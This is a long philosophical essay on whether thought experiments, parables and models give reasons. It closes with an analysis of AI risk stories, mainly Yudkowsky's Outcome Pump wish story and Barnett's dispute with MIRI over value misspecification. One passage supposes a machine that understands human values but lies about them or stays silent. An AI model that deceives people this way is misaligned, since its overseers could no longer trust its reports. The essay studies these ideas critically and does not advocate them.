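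Brown also gives an example from mathematics. To add the numbers from 1 to *n*, draw a staircase of unit squares with one square in the first row, two in the next, and so on down to *n*. A diagonal line cuts the staircase into a triangle with half the area of an *n*-by-*n* square, plus *n* leftover half-squares. The sum must therefore be *n*²/2 + *n*/2. With four rows it is 8 + 2, or 10. A standard proof by induction shows that the formula holds for 1 and that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Brown has often asked audiences of mathematicians whether they see that proof in the picture, and about half say they do, while the others insist that they see no induction at all.

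This counts against the second part of Norton's claim, about what goes on in people's heads, and Norton concedes that psychologists might settle that question. But Brown's theory has a worse problem. People know a lot about when eyesight fails, for example in dim light or with one eye covered, but Norton objects that nobody knows anything comparable about when the perception of natural laws fails. In the rod and slot case, Brown could tell which observer's insight had failed only by looking for the false premise, as Norton did. Galileo's early mistake about density strengthens the objection, because he already had the thought experiment and still did not see the law.

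### Imagining a particular case

Tamar Gendler's position lies between theirs. In *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), she argues that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same information would not. She does not think that anyone perceives laws of nature.

Line 7 of Galileo's argument shows Gendler's point most clearly. Logic shows only that one of the three premises must be rejected. A stubborn Aristotelian could keep the first by denying that two balls tied together have a single weight, or that tied objects have a natural speed. These replies look hopeless when people imagine the balls and the string, because they have handled string and know that it does not change how heavy things are. Gendler suggests that readers take part by asking what they would expect if they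 met the case, and may draw on experience they have never put into words.

Norton agrees that thought experiments can make people revise their concepts, but says arguments can as well. For example, Bertrand Russell overturned a theory of sets by deriving a contradiction from it. Norton also denies that imagining a scene is a better way to find the faulty premise, since the rod-and-slot thought experiment leads almost everyone to the wrong one.

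The two examples are less alike than this reply suggests, because readers have lifelong experience with tied objects but none with rods moving at nearly the speed of light. Imagination may well be a good guide to the first and a poor guide to the second. If so, Gendler can still defend her claim for familiar things, but she would need to say how familiar a case must be.

### Stuart's objection

Michael Stuart argues that Norton contradicts himself. Norton is also known for a theory of induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to others. If one pure sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, a chemist can infer that other pure samples will too. An inference of the same form fails for wax, because other lumps may not melt at 91°C just because one did. Norton argues that the bismuth inference is good because it depends on a fact about chemistry, that samples of the same element share a melting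 point.

Stuart (2020), in *The material theory of induction and the epistemology of thought experiments*, asks how the form of an inductive thought experiment could mark it as a good one if facts, rather than form, justify inductive arguments. A reader would have to know facts that may not be in the text. Stuart also worries that Norton counts as an argument anything that some present or future logic could assess, which makes the claim that thought experiments are arguments close to trivial.

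Norton could reply that logical form determines whether a thought experiment can be trusted only when it is deductive, like Galileo's refutation of Aristotle, and that the others depend on background facts. Stuart answers that everybody in the debate, including Brown, would agree about the role of background facts. Norton's theory would then no longer be distinctive, but writing the premises down would be just as useful. Under Stuart's own proposal, people still reconstruct the step from the imagined case to the general claim to see which facts it needs. Norton (2026) still holds that background facts warrant inductive inferences, so the tension remains.

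Stuart also separates performing a thought experiment from arguing with its result; the same person could do one well and the other badly. Einstein imagined moving a magnet past a wire, and then moving the wire past the magnet. The physics of his day explained the two cases quite differently, but the current is the same in both. On Stuart's account, imagining the scene supplies that fact, and a separate argument extends it to the rest of electrodynamics.

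### Verdicts that no experiment can check

In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon, and they landed together. Philosophers often imagine cases that no such experiment can test. In Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case, a man has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know it is there. Philosophers ask whether he knows the temperature or only believes it. Measuring the temperature won't answer that question. The evidence is what people say about the case, so it matters whether their answers stay the same.

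Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions*, gave 220 undergraduates a version of the Truetemp case in which a falling rock has rewired a man's brain. Some students first read about a chemist who had learned from a good journal that mixing two floor cleaners makes a poisonous gas, a clear case of knowledge. Others first read about a man who had a "special feeling" that a coin would land heads, and happened to be right. Although the Truetemp case itself was the same, students were less willing to say that the man knew the temperature after reading about the chemist, and more willing after reading about the coin.

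Later work makes the result look less alarming. In *On Intuitional Stability*, Jennifer Wright (2010) found that order affected verdicts about Truetemp but not about clear cases like the chemist and the coin, and that people were more confident about the clear cases. In *Truetemp Cooled Down*, Ziółkowski and colleagues (2023) found that verdicts about Truetemp were more stable than the original study had suggested.

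Trained philosophers' verdicts, like other people's, can depend on the order in which they consider the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested 324 professional philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics. Several cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, or by pushing one person into its path. People who considered the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two acts as equally bad. Order effects were about as large among the philosophers as in the other groups. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so they seem to have based those principles partly on an arbitrary feature of the presentation.

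In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the matter or already had a stable opinion on it. These results are stronger evidence against trusting thought experiments than the Truetemp study, because the participants knew the cases well and rely on them.

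### Do people in different places agree?

The best-known evidence of disagreement between cultures concerned Gettier cases, such as the lucky reading of a stopped clock. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) told students at an American university about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he believes she drives an American car. He does not know that thieves took the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of 66 students with Western backgrounds, 26% said Bob really knew that Jill drove an American car, compared with 57% of 23 students with East Asian backgrounds and 61% of 23 with South Asian backgrounds.

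Those figures did not hold up. If they had, philosophers might have mistaken a local habit for a fact about knowledge. Seyedsayamdost (2015) and Kim and Yuan (2015) repeated the study and found no such difference. Machery and colleagues (2017), in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, put Gettier cases to people in 23 countries and 17 languages, and most people almost everywhere denied that the lucky believer knew. The original groups of 23 were too small to support a firm conclusion.

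Experiments on philosophical verdicts have a fairly good replication record. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018), Cova and colleagues had 20 research teams repeat 40 published studies, and about 70% of the results held up, compared with 36% in a similar project in psychology. That doesn't show that 70% of verdicts are stable, since some of the studies that held up may have found instability. But it does mean that neither critics nor defenders of thought experiments can dismiss the whole literature.

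### Machery against unusual cases

Edouard Machery, who led the study in 23 countries, criticizes philosophers' reliance on cases in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He argues that verdicts vary with things that ought not to matter, such as order and wording, partly because of the cases themselves. The cases tend to be unusual, and they separate features that normally go together, as the trolley problem does by having an act of violence save more lives than it takes. They also include narrative detail that can sway a reader without bearing on the question.

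Machery concludes that philosophers should suspend judgment about cases of this kind unless they have reason to think their judgment about a particular case is reliable. He does not extend this to everyday judgments, such as whether a neighbour knows where he parked his car, because people have had plenty of practice with cases like these.

Timothy Williamson, whose *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) is a standard defence of such cases, denies that philosophers use any special faculty of intuition. He thinks that they use the same ability as a man who says that if he had missed the bus, he would have been late. His reconstruction of a Gettier case runs roughly as follows:

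1. Somebody could be in Bob's situation.
2. If somebody were, he would have a justified true belief without knowing.
3. So it is possible to have a justified true belief without knowledge.

The second premise is an ordinary "what if" judgment. People make mistakes in such judgments, but everyone needs them in daily life, and Williamson warns that a general doubt about them would extend far beyond philosophy. He also points out that Gettier cases happen in real life.

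Machery can answer that he doubts only verdicts about unusual cases, so his doubt need not spread to ordinary ones. Williamson seems to have the stronger position on Gettier cases, since they are not very strange and people across the world agree about them. Machery is more convincing about the trolley problem, where experts' verdicts change with the order of the questions. The evidence therefore favours judging verdicts case by case, and people's confidence in a verdict may be a rough guide to whether it will last. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Williamson himself argued that philosophers trust too many verdicts that come from quick and fallible rules of thumb.

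### What this means for invented stories

If Norton is right, an invented story supports its conclusion only as well as its premises do, so a critic should ask for those premises before arguing about the characters. Even if Brown's theory were true, it would support very few invented stories. He reserves direct insight for a handful of cases in which a single thought experiment both refutes a theory and establishes a law, and a story about sparrows is not such a case.

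Gendler argues that readers can learn something from an imagined scene that they could not learn from a list of premises. But the best examples involve things people have handled, such as balls and string. Readers have some experience of dangerous animals and of friends who put off the difficult part of a plan, so they may judge the flock well. They have no experience of a machine more capable than all of humanity, and picturing one vividly doesn't give them any. Stuart's objection also applies, because generalizing from one flock requires knowing whether the case is typical, and readers can't learn that from the story.

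Most people would probably say that Pastus is reckless to fetch the egg before anyone knows how to tame an owl. Williamson could treat that as an ordinary judgment about preparing for danger and count it as evidence for a premise. Machery would be more suspicious of a story in which a superintelligence has none of the motives that go with intelligence in people, because readers have never encountered intelligence without those motives. A writer could use the Truetemp design to test how far to trust readers' verdicts on such a story. Some people would read it after a tale about a harmless machine and others after a tale about a murderous one, and the writer would see whether the two groups still agree.

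## Can a parable give reasons for its own moral?

Aristotle thought that an invented story could support a conclusion, though usually less well than a real event. In book II, chapter 20 of the *Rhetoric*, he divides the arguments that suit every kind of speech into enthymemes and examples. An enthymeme is a short deductive argument, often with an unstated premise. An example works like induction, because it starts from particular cases. A speaker can take an example from history or invent one, and Aristotle counts fables among the invented ones.

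Aristotle's historical example concerns Persia. Darius and Xerxes each seized Egypt before crossing the Aegean, so the Greeks must not let the present king take it. His example of a fable comes from the poet Stesichorus. The people of Himera had made Phalaris military dictator and were about to give him a bodyguard, so Stesichorus told them about a horse that wanted revenge on a stag for spoiling its pasture. A man agreed to help if the horse would wear a bridle and let him ride it, carrying javelins. The horse accepted and became the man's slave. Stesichorus warned the people that they were already wearing the bridle, and that a bodyguard would put Phalaris on their backs.

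Aristotle says that fables are fairly easy to invent and real parallels are hard to find, but he thought real events more valuable to a political speaker because the future is mostly like the past. The argument about Persia would be weaker if Darius had never taken Egypt. Stesichorus's argument doesn't need a real horse, but a friend of Phalaris could have answered it with a fable in which the man catches the stag and climbs down. Elsewhere in the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle reaches a similar conclusion from history: Dionysius must be planning to become a tyrant because he wants a bodyguard, and Peisistratus and Theagenes both asked for one before they became tyrants. An opponent could not cancel those two cases with an invented one.

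Aristotle advised speakers to use enthymemes where they could and to add examples afterwards, like witnesses. He thought a speaker who begins with examples needs many, but one is enough at the end. The Roman teacher Quintilian wrote in the *Institutio Oratoria* that fables appeal most to uneducated people, who are less suspicious of fiction and readily agree with arguments that please them. That might explain how a fable could win a vote in Himera, but it doesn't show whether the fable gave the voters a reason.

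### Rewriting a parable as an argument

In *Logic, Parables, and Argument*, Govier and Ayers (2012) tried to rewrite several parables as numbered premises and a conclusion to find out whether they contain reasons. They put an asterisk beside anything the story leaves unstated, and added it only if the wording or context gave some ground for it. They did not assume that every story is an argument. But if the best argument anyone can find in a parable is very weak, that counts against the idea that the parable supports its moral.

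One of three problems with their method is that a parable describes a single case, but its moral usually covers many. In a story by the Hindu teacher Sri Ramakrishna, a man wakes his neighbours at night to get a light for his smoke, although he is holding a lit lantern. The moral is that what a man seeks is very near him. One man's forgetfulness is poor evidence for such a general claim, and Govier and Ayers thought it more charitable not to treat the story as an argument.

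An African parable about a son and a slave gives more of a reason for its moral. A woman is jealous of her slave, who does everything better than her son. She poisons the slave's dinner and makes it look more attractive than her son's to hide what she has done, so her son eats it and dies. Govier and Ayers reconstruct the reasoning roughly like this: a woman who tried to poison a slave in her household might poison her own son; she would not want to poison her son; so she should not poison the slave; therefore nobody should try to harm anyone. The last step goes much too far. It would be more plausible if the conclusion covered only victims who live close to someone the poisoner loves, but Govier and Ayers found no hint in the story of how to restrict it. The reason is also odd, because it would not apply to a poisoner who could make sure that only the intended victim ate the poison.

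Another problem is that a premise is supposed to be true, but the events of a parable never happened. Govier and Ayers solve this by writing the premises as conditionals, an idea they took from A. H. Parker's work on the parables of Jesus. For example, "A woman poisoned her son by mistake" is false if there was no such woman, but "If a woman poisoned one of two dinners, the wrong person might eat it" can still be true. Readers can judge the conditional from everyday experience.

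Parker thought that the conditional in a parable was always common sense. The parable of the labourers in the vineyard does not fit this view. In it, a landowner pays men who worked for an hour the same as men who worked all day. People remember the story because few employers would do this. Common sense counts against paying the men equally, so anyone who accepts the moral, that God rewards late repentance as fully as early repentance, must have some other reason to think that God would act like the landowner.

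### Likeness, membership and symbols

Govier and Ayers use "representation" for their remaining problem, which is how a story about one thing can be about something else. They answer that a story can do this by analogy, by instance or by symbol, and that each needs to be checked differently.

In an analogy, the thing in the story resembles the real subject. Jesus tells of a man who knocks at a friend's door at midnight to borrow three loaves for a guest. The friend is in bed and refuses, but gives in because the man keeps asking. To conclude from this that God will help people who persist in prayer, a reader needs the premise that God is like the friend. But the friend gives in partly because he wants to go back to sleep, and there is little reason to expect God to have that motive.

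An instance in a parable belongs to the class that the moral is about. The wounded man in the parable of the Good Samaritan, for example, is a stranger in need, not just something that resembles one. A priest and a Levite pass him by, while a Samaritan bandages him and pays for his room at an inn. Jesus tells the parable to a lawyer who has asked who counts as a neighbour, and its moral is that mercy makes someone a neighbour, whatever his status and whether or not he knew the victim. Govier and Ayers said this was not obviously a poor argument, which is one of their more favourable verdicts, but they had to add the premise that it is good to treat a needy stranger as a neighbour. Most readers already accept that premise, but the story contains no separate argument for it that might persuade someone who doubted it.

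A symbol need not resemble what it stands for, as when a pen stands for an author. In *Nathan the Wise*, a play by the eighteenth-century German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, a father owns a ring that makes its wearer beloved of God and man. He cannot choose among his three sons, so he has two perfect copies made and gives each son a ring. The sons quarrel over who has the original. A judge, unable to tell the rings apart, advises each son to live as if his own were real and to deserve the love it promises. The rings stand for Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and the moral is that believers should prove their faith by how they live.

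Govier and Ayers admitted that they did not know how to assess a premise such as "the ring symbolises the true faith", so they declined to call an argument cogent if it depended on one. A cogent argument has acceptable premises that properly support its conclusion. They may have been too cautious, because the symbol only establishes what the story is about. The argument also needs the claim that nobody can tell which religion is true, just as nobody can tell which ring is the original, and people can debate that claim in the ordinary way. The sultan Saladin does so in the play when he objects that the three religions obviously differ, and Nathan replies that they all rest on beliefs that nobody can prove.

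Some logicians doubt that parables contain arguments. Ronald Munson, who covered them in a textbook, held that they only illustrate their morals. His example is a knight who asks three stonemasons what they are doing. The first says he is smoothing a stone, the second that he is making a keystone and the third that he is building a cathedral. Govier and Ayers agreed that some parables only illustrate, but thought Munson had generalised too quickly. They cited as a counterexample the parable of four blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and quarrel about its shape, because it offers an explanation of why people disagree about God. They conceded that its conclusion, that people who dispute about God know only limited aspects of him, may be more plausible on its own than with the parable as support.

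### The magnet and the filings

Oscar Wilde told a story about some steel filings that lived near a magnet. A few of them suddenly wanted to visit it, and the desire spread to the others. They argued about whether to go today or tomorrow, and some said it was their duty and they should have gone long ago. As they argued, they drifted closer without noticing. At last they cried that they would go at once, and swept across in a single mass. The magnet smiled, because the filings had no doubt they were visiting of their own free will.

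The novelist Jorge Luis Borges cited this in an interview as a short story with philosophical rigour, though he added that he was no philosopher. Govier and Ayers tested the praise by reconstructing the argument. In other words than theirs, and with their asterisks for what Wilde left unstated, it goes like this:

1. If steel filings had minds, they would all want to travel to a nearby magnet.
2. They could then believe that they were going by their own free choice.
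3. \*In fact, the laws of magnetism would be moving them.
4. So filings that believed they were going freely would be wrong.
5. \*People are like these filings, because they are physical objects wholly subject to physical laws.
6. \*Nothing wholly subject to physical laws can choose freely.
7. \*So people who believe that they choose freely are wrong.

Premise 6 begs the question by assuming what the argument is supposed to prove. People who disagree about free will often disagree about this assumption. Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if physical laws govern it, as long as it comes from the person's own wishes and reasoning. They can accept premise 5 and everything that happens to the filings, and still reject the conclusion. Someone who believes in an immaterial soul would reject premise 5 instead.

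The story makes premise 6 easy to overlook. Wilde's filings drift towards the magnet while they are still arguing, so their arguing makes no difference to where they go. But when a woman spends a week deciding whether to take a job, her deliberation is usually part of why she takes it, even if physics governs every step. If the filings could vote, and stopped moving whenever a majority wanted to stay, they would still obey physical laws, but it would be much less obvious that they were wrong to think they had a choice.

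### What a parable can prove

Govier and Ayers concluded that parables can contain arguments, but that these are rarely cogent. When they wrote the arguments out, they found analogies, deductions and generalisations from a single case, but no special narrative kind of reasoning. A story's charm also distracts people from checking its logic, so Govier and Ayers judged that arguing through stories brings more risks than benefits for anyone who wants to know what is true.

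They reconstructed only six parables, which they chose themselves, so "rarely" is a judgment from a small sample. They also set aside the philosopher Michael Stingl's suggestion to read a parable as the answer to whatever question prompted it. They thought this would suit stories from an oral tradition better than teaching parables for a general audience. Yet one of their strongest examples, the Good Samaritan, answers a lawyer's question, and without that question it would be harder to say what the story is supposed to support.

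*Pursuing Reason* (Govier 2026) reprints the paper alongside newer essays. One of these discusses theorists who treat argument as a process between people rather than a set of premises and a conclusion, and who therefore count many more narratives as arguments. Govier finds the process view too vague and says it lacks clear standards for judging whether an argument is good. John Norton's thesis that thought experiments are arguments also relies on premises that a critic can inspect.

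Govier and Ayers conceded that many parables succeed if the conclusion is only that something is possible. The story of the son and the slave, for example, shows that someone who means to harm one person can harm another. But they thought this so banal that it hardly needed an argument. They also doubted that people who tell parables usually mean anything so modest, since teachers want a lesson that applies to a range of cases.

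Whether a possibility is banal depends on what people believed beforehand. If a town council insists that a new alarm can't fail without warning, an engineer tells them something important by describing one way it could. But the failure she describes must be possible, unlike Norton's motor that powers itself. Her listeners need to know enough about alarms to see that nothing rules the failure out, and they need more than the story to learn how likely it is.

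### Who supplies the moral?

A lawyer told the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright that the vineyard parable was about contracts, though many people read it as a promise to those who repent late. On his reading, you get what you agreed to, and you shouldn't complain if somebody else gets more. He applied it to Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, where investors lost heavily in the late 1980s and early 1990s and some of them sued their agents for negligence. When Lloyd's offered a settlement, those who had sued said the money should go to them because they had borne the burden of the fight. The others said they had the same legal claims. The lawyer thought the parable settled the matter, and he dismissed everyone's ideas of fairness.

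Cartwright (2010), in *Models*, used such cases to distinguish fables from parables. A fable includes its moral, whereas most well-known parables need one from outside. She took the distinction from Lessing. In one of his fables, a marten eats a grouse, a fox kills the marten and a wolf kills the fox. The moral is that the weaker are always prey to the stronger. Lessing held that the grouse *is* the weaker party and does not merely resemble it. The general claim takes a particular form in each case. A grouse is weaker because it is slow and has no sharp teeth, and being prey means something eats it. A worker might be weaker because he has no union and no savings, and for him being prey means long hours and low pay.

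Cartwright cares about this because physicists and economists also describe situations that nobody has ever seen. Galileo's balls roll down planes without friction, and one economic model contains only young and old workers, who want nothing but leisure and income. In *Fables and Models* (1991), she had likened scientific models to fables. The lesson of a model, like the moral of a fable, can hold far beyond the case that illustrates it if stated in general enough terms. Suppose an experiment on a flat surface shows that an object with no forces acting on it travels in a straight line. That is false on the surface of a sphere, where the object follows a great circle, like an aeroplane on a long flight. But a more abstract statement is true in both cases, namely that the object takes the shortest path the surface allows.

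Cartwright later decided that this had been too optimistic, because a model doesn't show which abstraction is right. Scientists can describe the same result in several general vocabularies, and the resulting lessons may lead to opposite predictions about the real case. That makes most models more like parables. To choose a lesson, scientists need well-tested theory and knowledge of many other cases, and she thinks they usually need the same help to draw lessons from real experiments.

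Govier and Ayers objected that many Hindu and Buddhist parables state their morals openly. In one, the Buddha describes a man who builds a raft to cross a river, then says that his own teachings are like the raft, useful for crossing but not for carrying around afterwards. This objection is mostly about the meaning of the word "parable", and it barely weakens Cartwright's point about models. Stating a moral tells readers which lesson the author wants them to draw, but doesn't show that the story supports it. The moral of Lessing's fable includes the word "always", but the story has only three animals, and any grouse that has ever escaped a marten is a counterexample.

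### Credible worlds

The economist Robert Sugden is more hopeful about invented cases. His favourite comes from Thomas Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). Schelling tells readers to scatter dimes and pennies over a grid of 64 squares, leaving some empty. The rule might be that at least a third of a coin's neighbours must be of its own kind. The reader moves each coin that fails this rule to the nearest empty square where it would meet it, and continues until every coin meets it. The coins usually end up in sharply separated blocks, although the rule only requires a third of a coin's neighbours to match. Schelling suggested that American cities might be racially segregated even if most people would be happy in a mixed area and only disliked being heavily outnumbered.

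Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, sets this beside George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. In Akerlof's imaginary market, sellers know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth half as much again to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. Suppose the price is $1,000. Only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell, and if quality is evenly spread from zero upwards, those cars are worth $500 to their owners on average. They are therefore worth $750 to buyers, who won't pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every price up to the value of the best car:

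average value to owners = *p*/2

average value to buyers = 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4, which is less than *p*

So nobody trades, but if buyers and sellers were equally ignorant, they would.

The mathematics proves this only for Akerlof's imaginary market. Real cities are not grids of 64 squares, and real used cars do sell, so readers have to make an inductive leap to learn anything about real cities or markets. Sugden asks what could justify that leap. Changing the details helps a little. If the coins still separate on a board of hexagons, the result does not depend on the squares, but this shows only that one imaginary city behaves like another.

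Sugden answers that readers can trust an inference from a model to the real world more when the model describes a world that could be real. He compares a good model to a realistic novel, in which the people are invented but behave as such people would. Its assumptions have to fit together, so its characters can't be brilliant in one scene and dim in the next. The assumptions also have to fit what people know about causes in the real world. For example, there is psychological and sociological evidence that many people have the kind of mild preferences Schelling gave his coins. People expect Cleveland to resemble Baltimore because similar forces operate in both, and Sugden sees no reason in principle why an imaginary city could not support a similar inference.

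Sugden asks more of invented cases than Govier and Ayers do when they allow that a parable can show something to be possible. He thinks it is incomplete to read Schelling as showing only that mild preferences *could* produce segregation. Schelling wrote something close to that himself, but he also wrote pages about real behaviour, such as where black and white players sat in the cafeteria of a baseball training camp. Sugden thinks those pages would be pointless unless Schelling were sketching an explanation that he expected to be true.

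Credibility is still weak evidence on its own. Banks and landlords who turn black families away could produce the same segregated pattern as Schelling's coins, and a story about them would be at least as credible. Sugden admits that he cannot fully say what makes a model credible, and that nobody has really succeeded in justifying induction. In the examples he admires, much of the support comes from what people already knew about buyers and neighbours. The models show what follows from those facts when many people act at once, which is hard to see without them. Few parables work out consequences in this way. Stesichorus could have had the man dismount, but a reader who follows Schelling's rules cannot choose where the coins end up.

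### Learning from literature

Philosophers who argue that literature can teach face a sharper version of the same doubt. In "The Wheel of Virtue" (2002), Noël Carroll answers three common objections: the general truths in novels are banal, novels give no evidence for them, and novels do not argue for them. He replies that philosophers' thought experiments are also fictions that report no observations, yet philosophers accept that people learn from them. Anyone who accepts this should accept that some novels teach in the same way.

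Carroll mainly has in mind knowledge of concepts, especially virtues and vices. A novelist can present several characters who have a quality to different degrees, as E. M. Forster does with imagination in *Howards End*, and readers work out where the quality begins and ends by comparing them. This is a good reply to the charge of banality. A man may know that flattery is bad and still not recognise it when his deputy praises him, and a novel might help him notice. But the novel contains no evidence about whether his own boss is honest or his own deputy sincere. Carroll's defence also shares the problems of thought experiments, including that people's verdicts change with the order of the cases.

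Milligan (2019), in *Thought Experiments and Novels*, thinks the two forms can lead to different kinds of knowledge, and tries to distinguish them by asking what it takes for each to fail. A parable is hard to classify this way because it is usually as brief as a thought experiment but depends on characters, as a novel does.

Gilbert Plumer has the boldest proposal. He wrote a chapter for *Narration as Argument* (2017), a collection edited by the Spanish philosopher Paula Olmos, on how a whole work of fiction could be an argument. Most people would say that it argues by analogy. Plumer prefers this:

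1. The story is believable.
2. It could be believable only if people really do think and behave in certain ways.
3. So people really do think and behave in those ways.

This treats a reader's reaction as evidence, which may be fair for familiar behaviour, because people have a lifetime of experience with one another. But the second premise is doubtful. Readers have also believed in wicked stepmothers and noble highwaymen because they knew them from other stories. Plumer has novels in mind, which give readers hundreds of pages to notice that a character is false, whereas a parable may be only ten lines long.

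His argument fits part of Stesichorus's fable. Horses do not bargain, but most listeners would recognise someone so eager for revenge that he accepts terms he will regret, and that gives them some reason to distrust their own eagerness. They also had to decide whether Phalaris would give up power once he had dealt with their enemies, and for that they needed to know about Phalaris, or at least about other men who had asked for bodyguards.

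## When does an AI risk story test a premise?

A story can test a premise by giving a counterexample, even if it supplies no evidence about real events. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers the claim that people should always return what they borrow. He imagines a man who lends a friend weapons, goes mad and asks for them back. The friend should not return them, so the claim is false.

A story may also show that something is possible, like the engineer's account of how a town's new alarm could fail without warning. Or it can expose an assumption readers did not know they held. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son. The surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, saying "He's my son". People who find this puzzling have assumed the surgeon is a man.

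A counterexample refutes a claim that something always happens, but not a claim that it usually happens. A possible event may still be very unlikely, and a hidden assumption, once noticed, may turn out to be true. Two of the best-known AI parables show how much a story can do within these limits.

### A wish that comes true

In his 2007 post *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The Pump does not understand English, so the person holds up a photo of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

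The Pump also has a regret button and makes any future in which someone presses it extremely unlikely. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. If he had ruled out explosions in advance, his mother would have fallen from a window and broken her neck.

The story is a counterexample to the claim that describing the outcome you want is enough. Rewritten as premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

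1. The user asked for his mother to be far from the centre of the building.
2. An explosion that throws her body into the air puts her far from the centre.
3. The user did not want that.
4. So an outcome can fit a person's description without being what the person wanted.

This is a good argument, and it does not need the time machine. Gas mains explode in real life, and all four lines would still be true if this one had exploded by chance. The time machine only explains why this outcome happens instead of a more ordinary one.

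Yudkowsky's story reaches the same conclusion as the story of King Midas, that getting exactly what you asked for can be disastrous, but it also exposes a less familiar assumption. He writes that "Get my mother out of the building" sounds safer than it is because people don't even consider the plans they would hate most. A reader who is shocked when an explosion throws her out had probably ruled out that plan without noticing.

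The post also gives a real example. Some early biologists thought that if nature favoured groups with small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism instead, especially of immature females. Unlike the burning building story, this case is evidence that intelligent people can overlook a solution because they would never choose it themselves.

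### Turning the Pump's knobs

The Pump's most important setting is the reset probability its user assigns to each outcome. The odds of ending up in a given future depend on how likely that future was anyway, multiplied by the chance that the Pump does not reset it. In the post's example, a Pump that resets 99% of heads and 1% of tails makes tails 99 times as likely as heads.

Suppose that a firefighter had a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother out, and that an explosion had a 1 in 100,000 chance of throwing her further. A gentle setting might reset 99% of the futures with a rescue and 90% of those with an explosion:

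rescue: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

explosion: 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001

The rescue is still 1,000 times as likely as the explosion. But if the user cares so much about extra distance that the Pump resets all but one in a billion of the rescues, the explosion becomes 10,000 times as likely as the rescue. The description of the goal is equally incomplete in both cases, but it is dangerous only when the Pump pushes hard. How hard the Pump pushes ought to matter, and Yudkowsky agrees, since he puts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent in a separate class.

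We can also vary who receives the wish. If the user shouts the same words to a firefighter, the firefighter won't blow up the building. The words leave out as much as the Pump's settings did, but the firefighter fills in the rest. A short description can therefore be enough for a listener who completes it as the speaker would. The post allows for this, because its safe genies are those you can simply ask to do what you should wish for.

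A reader might also reverse the button, so that the Pump resets time unless the user presses it to approve. A beam falling on the user would then no longer prevent a reset. But the Pump still wouldn't reset time if the user pressed the button too early, before learning that his mother had died on the way to hospital. Approval is a much better target than distance, but the user can still approve an outcome he doesn't want.

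Yudkowsky draws a far stronger conclusion than the counterexample supports: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." To support it, he asks whether you would accept the death of the family dog to save your mother, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue. Most people can answer such questions without ever having listed them, so a complete description of what they want would be very long. But that doesn't show that every safe wish needs the complete description. A weak device, or one that mostly does what people would do anyway, could grant many wishes safely with a much shorter description.

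### The dispute over the moral

Sixteen years later, language models had made part of this look out of date. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they had said. Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, cited the wish story as some of the evidence for their earlier views.

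Barnett's argument depends on separating three things a machine might do. It might understand human values but lie about them or stay silent. It might tell people openly which outcomes are good and bad, so that they could use its answers to define a goal. Or it might care about those values itself. Barnett thought that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could do the second about as well as an average person, and that it generally did what people meant instead of what they literally asked. He did not claim that it cared about human values, and he wrote at the top of his post that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand them.

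He also cited a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence of MIRI's earlier views. In it, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's goal left out other things Mickey cared about.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the wish story saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He said its point was the algorithmic complexity of those values, which roughly means the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce a person's judgments. That complexity matters to a larger argument because it affects how much developers would have to get a superintelligence to *want*.

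Both men can therefore accept the counterexample. They add different premises to it:

| | Barnett | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| From the story | A short description leaves out much of what people want | The same |
| Added premise | Language models can now supply much of what is missing, on request | A superintelligence would have to want all of it, not just know it |
| Conclusion | Specifying a good goal is easier than MIRI suggested | Knowing what people want does not make a machine safe |

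The story can't show which added premise matters more, because the Pump has neither knowledge nor desires. Changing the Pump helps a little. A Pump that knew everything about the mother but still favoured getting her far from the building would cause the same explosion, whereas one that shared her child's wishes would send the firefighter. So the story fits Yudkowsky's account of it better than the reading he complained about.

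He is less convincing when he says that the example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". That is true of the Pump, but the post also discusses genies of greater and lesser intelligence, and in his own note he makes the story part of an argument about superintelligence, so readers had reason to connect it with AI.

Barnett has a good point about how people used the story. If someone uses it to argue that nobody can convey a complicated wish to a machine, the success of language models counts against that conclusion, but not against the claim that an outcome can fit a description and still be terrible.

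### What experiments add

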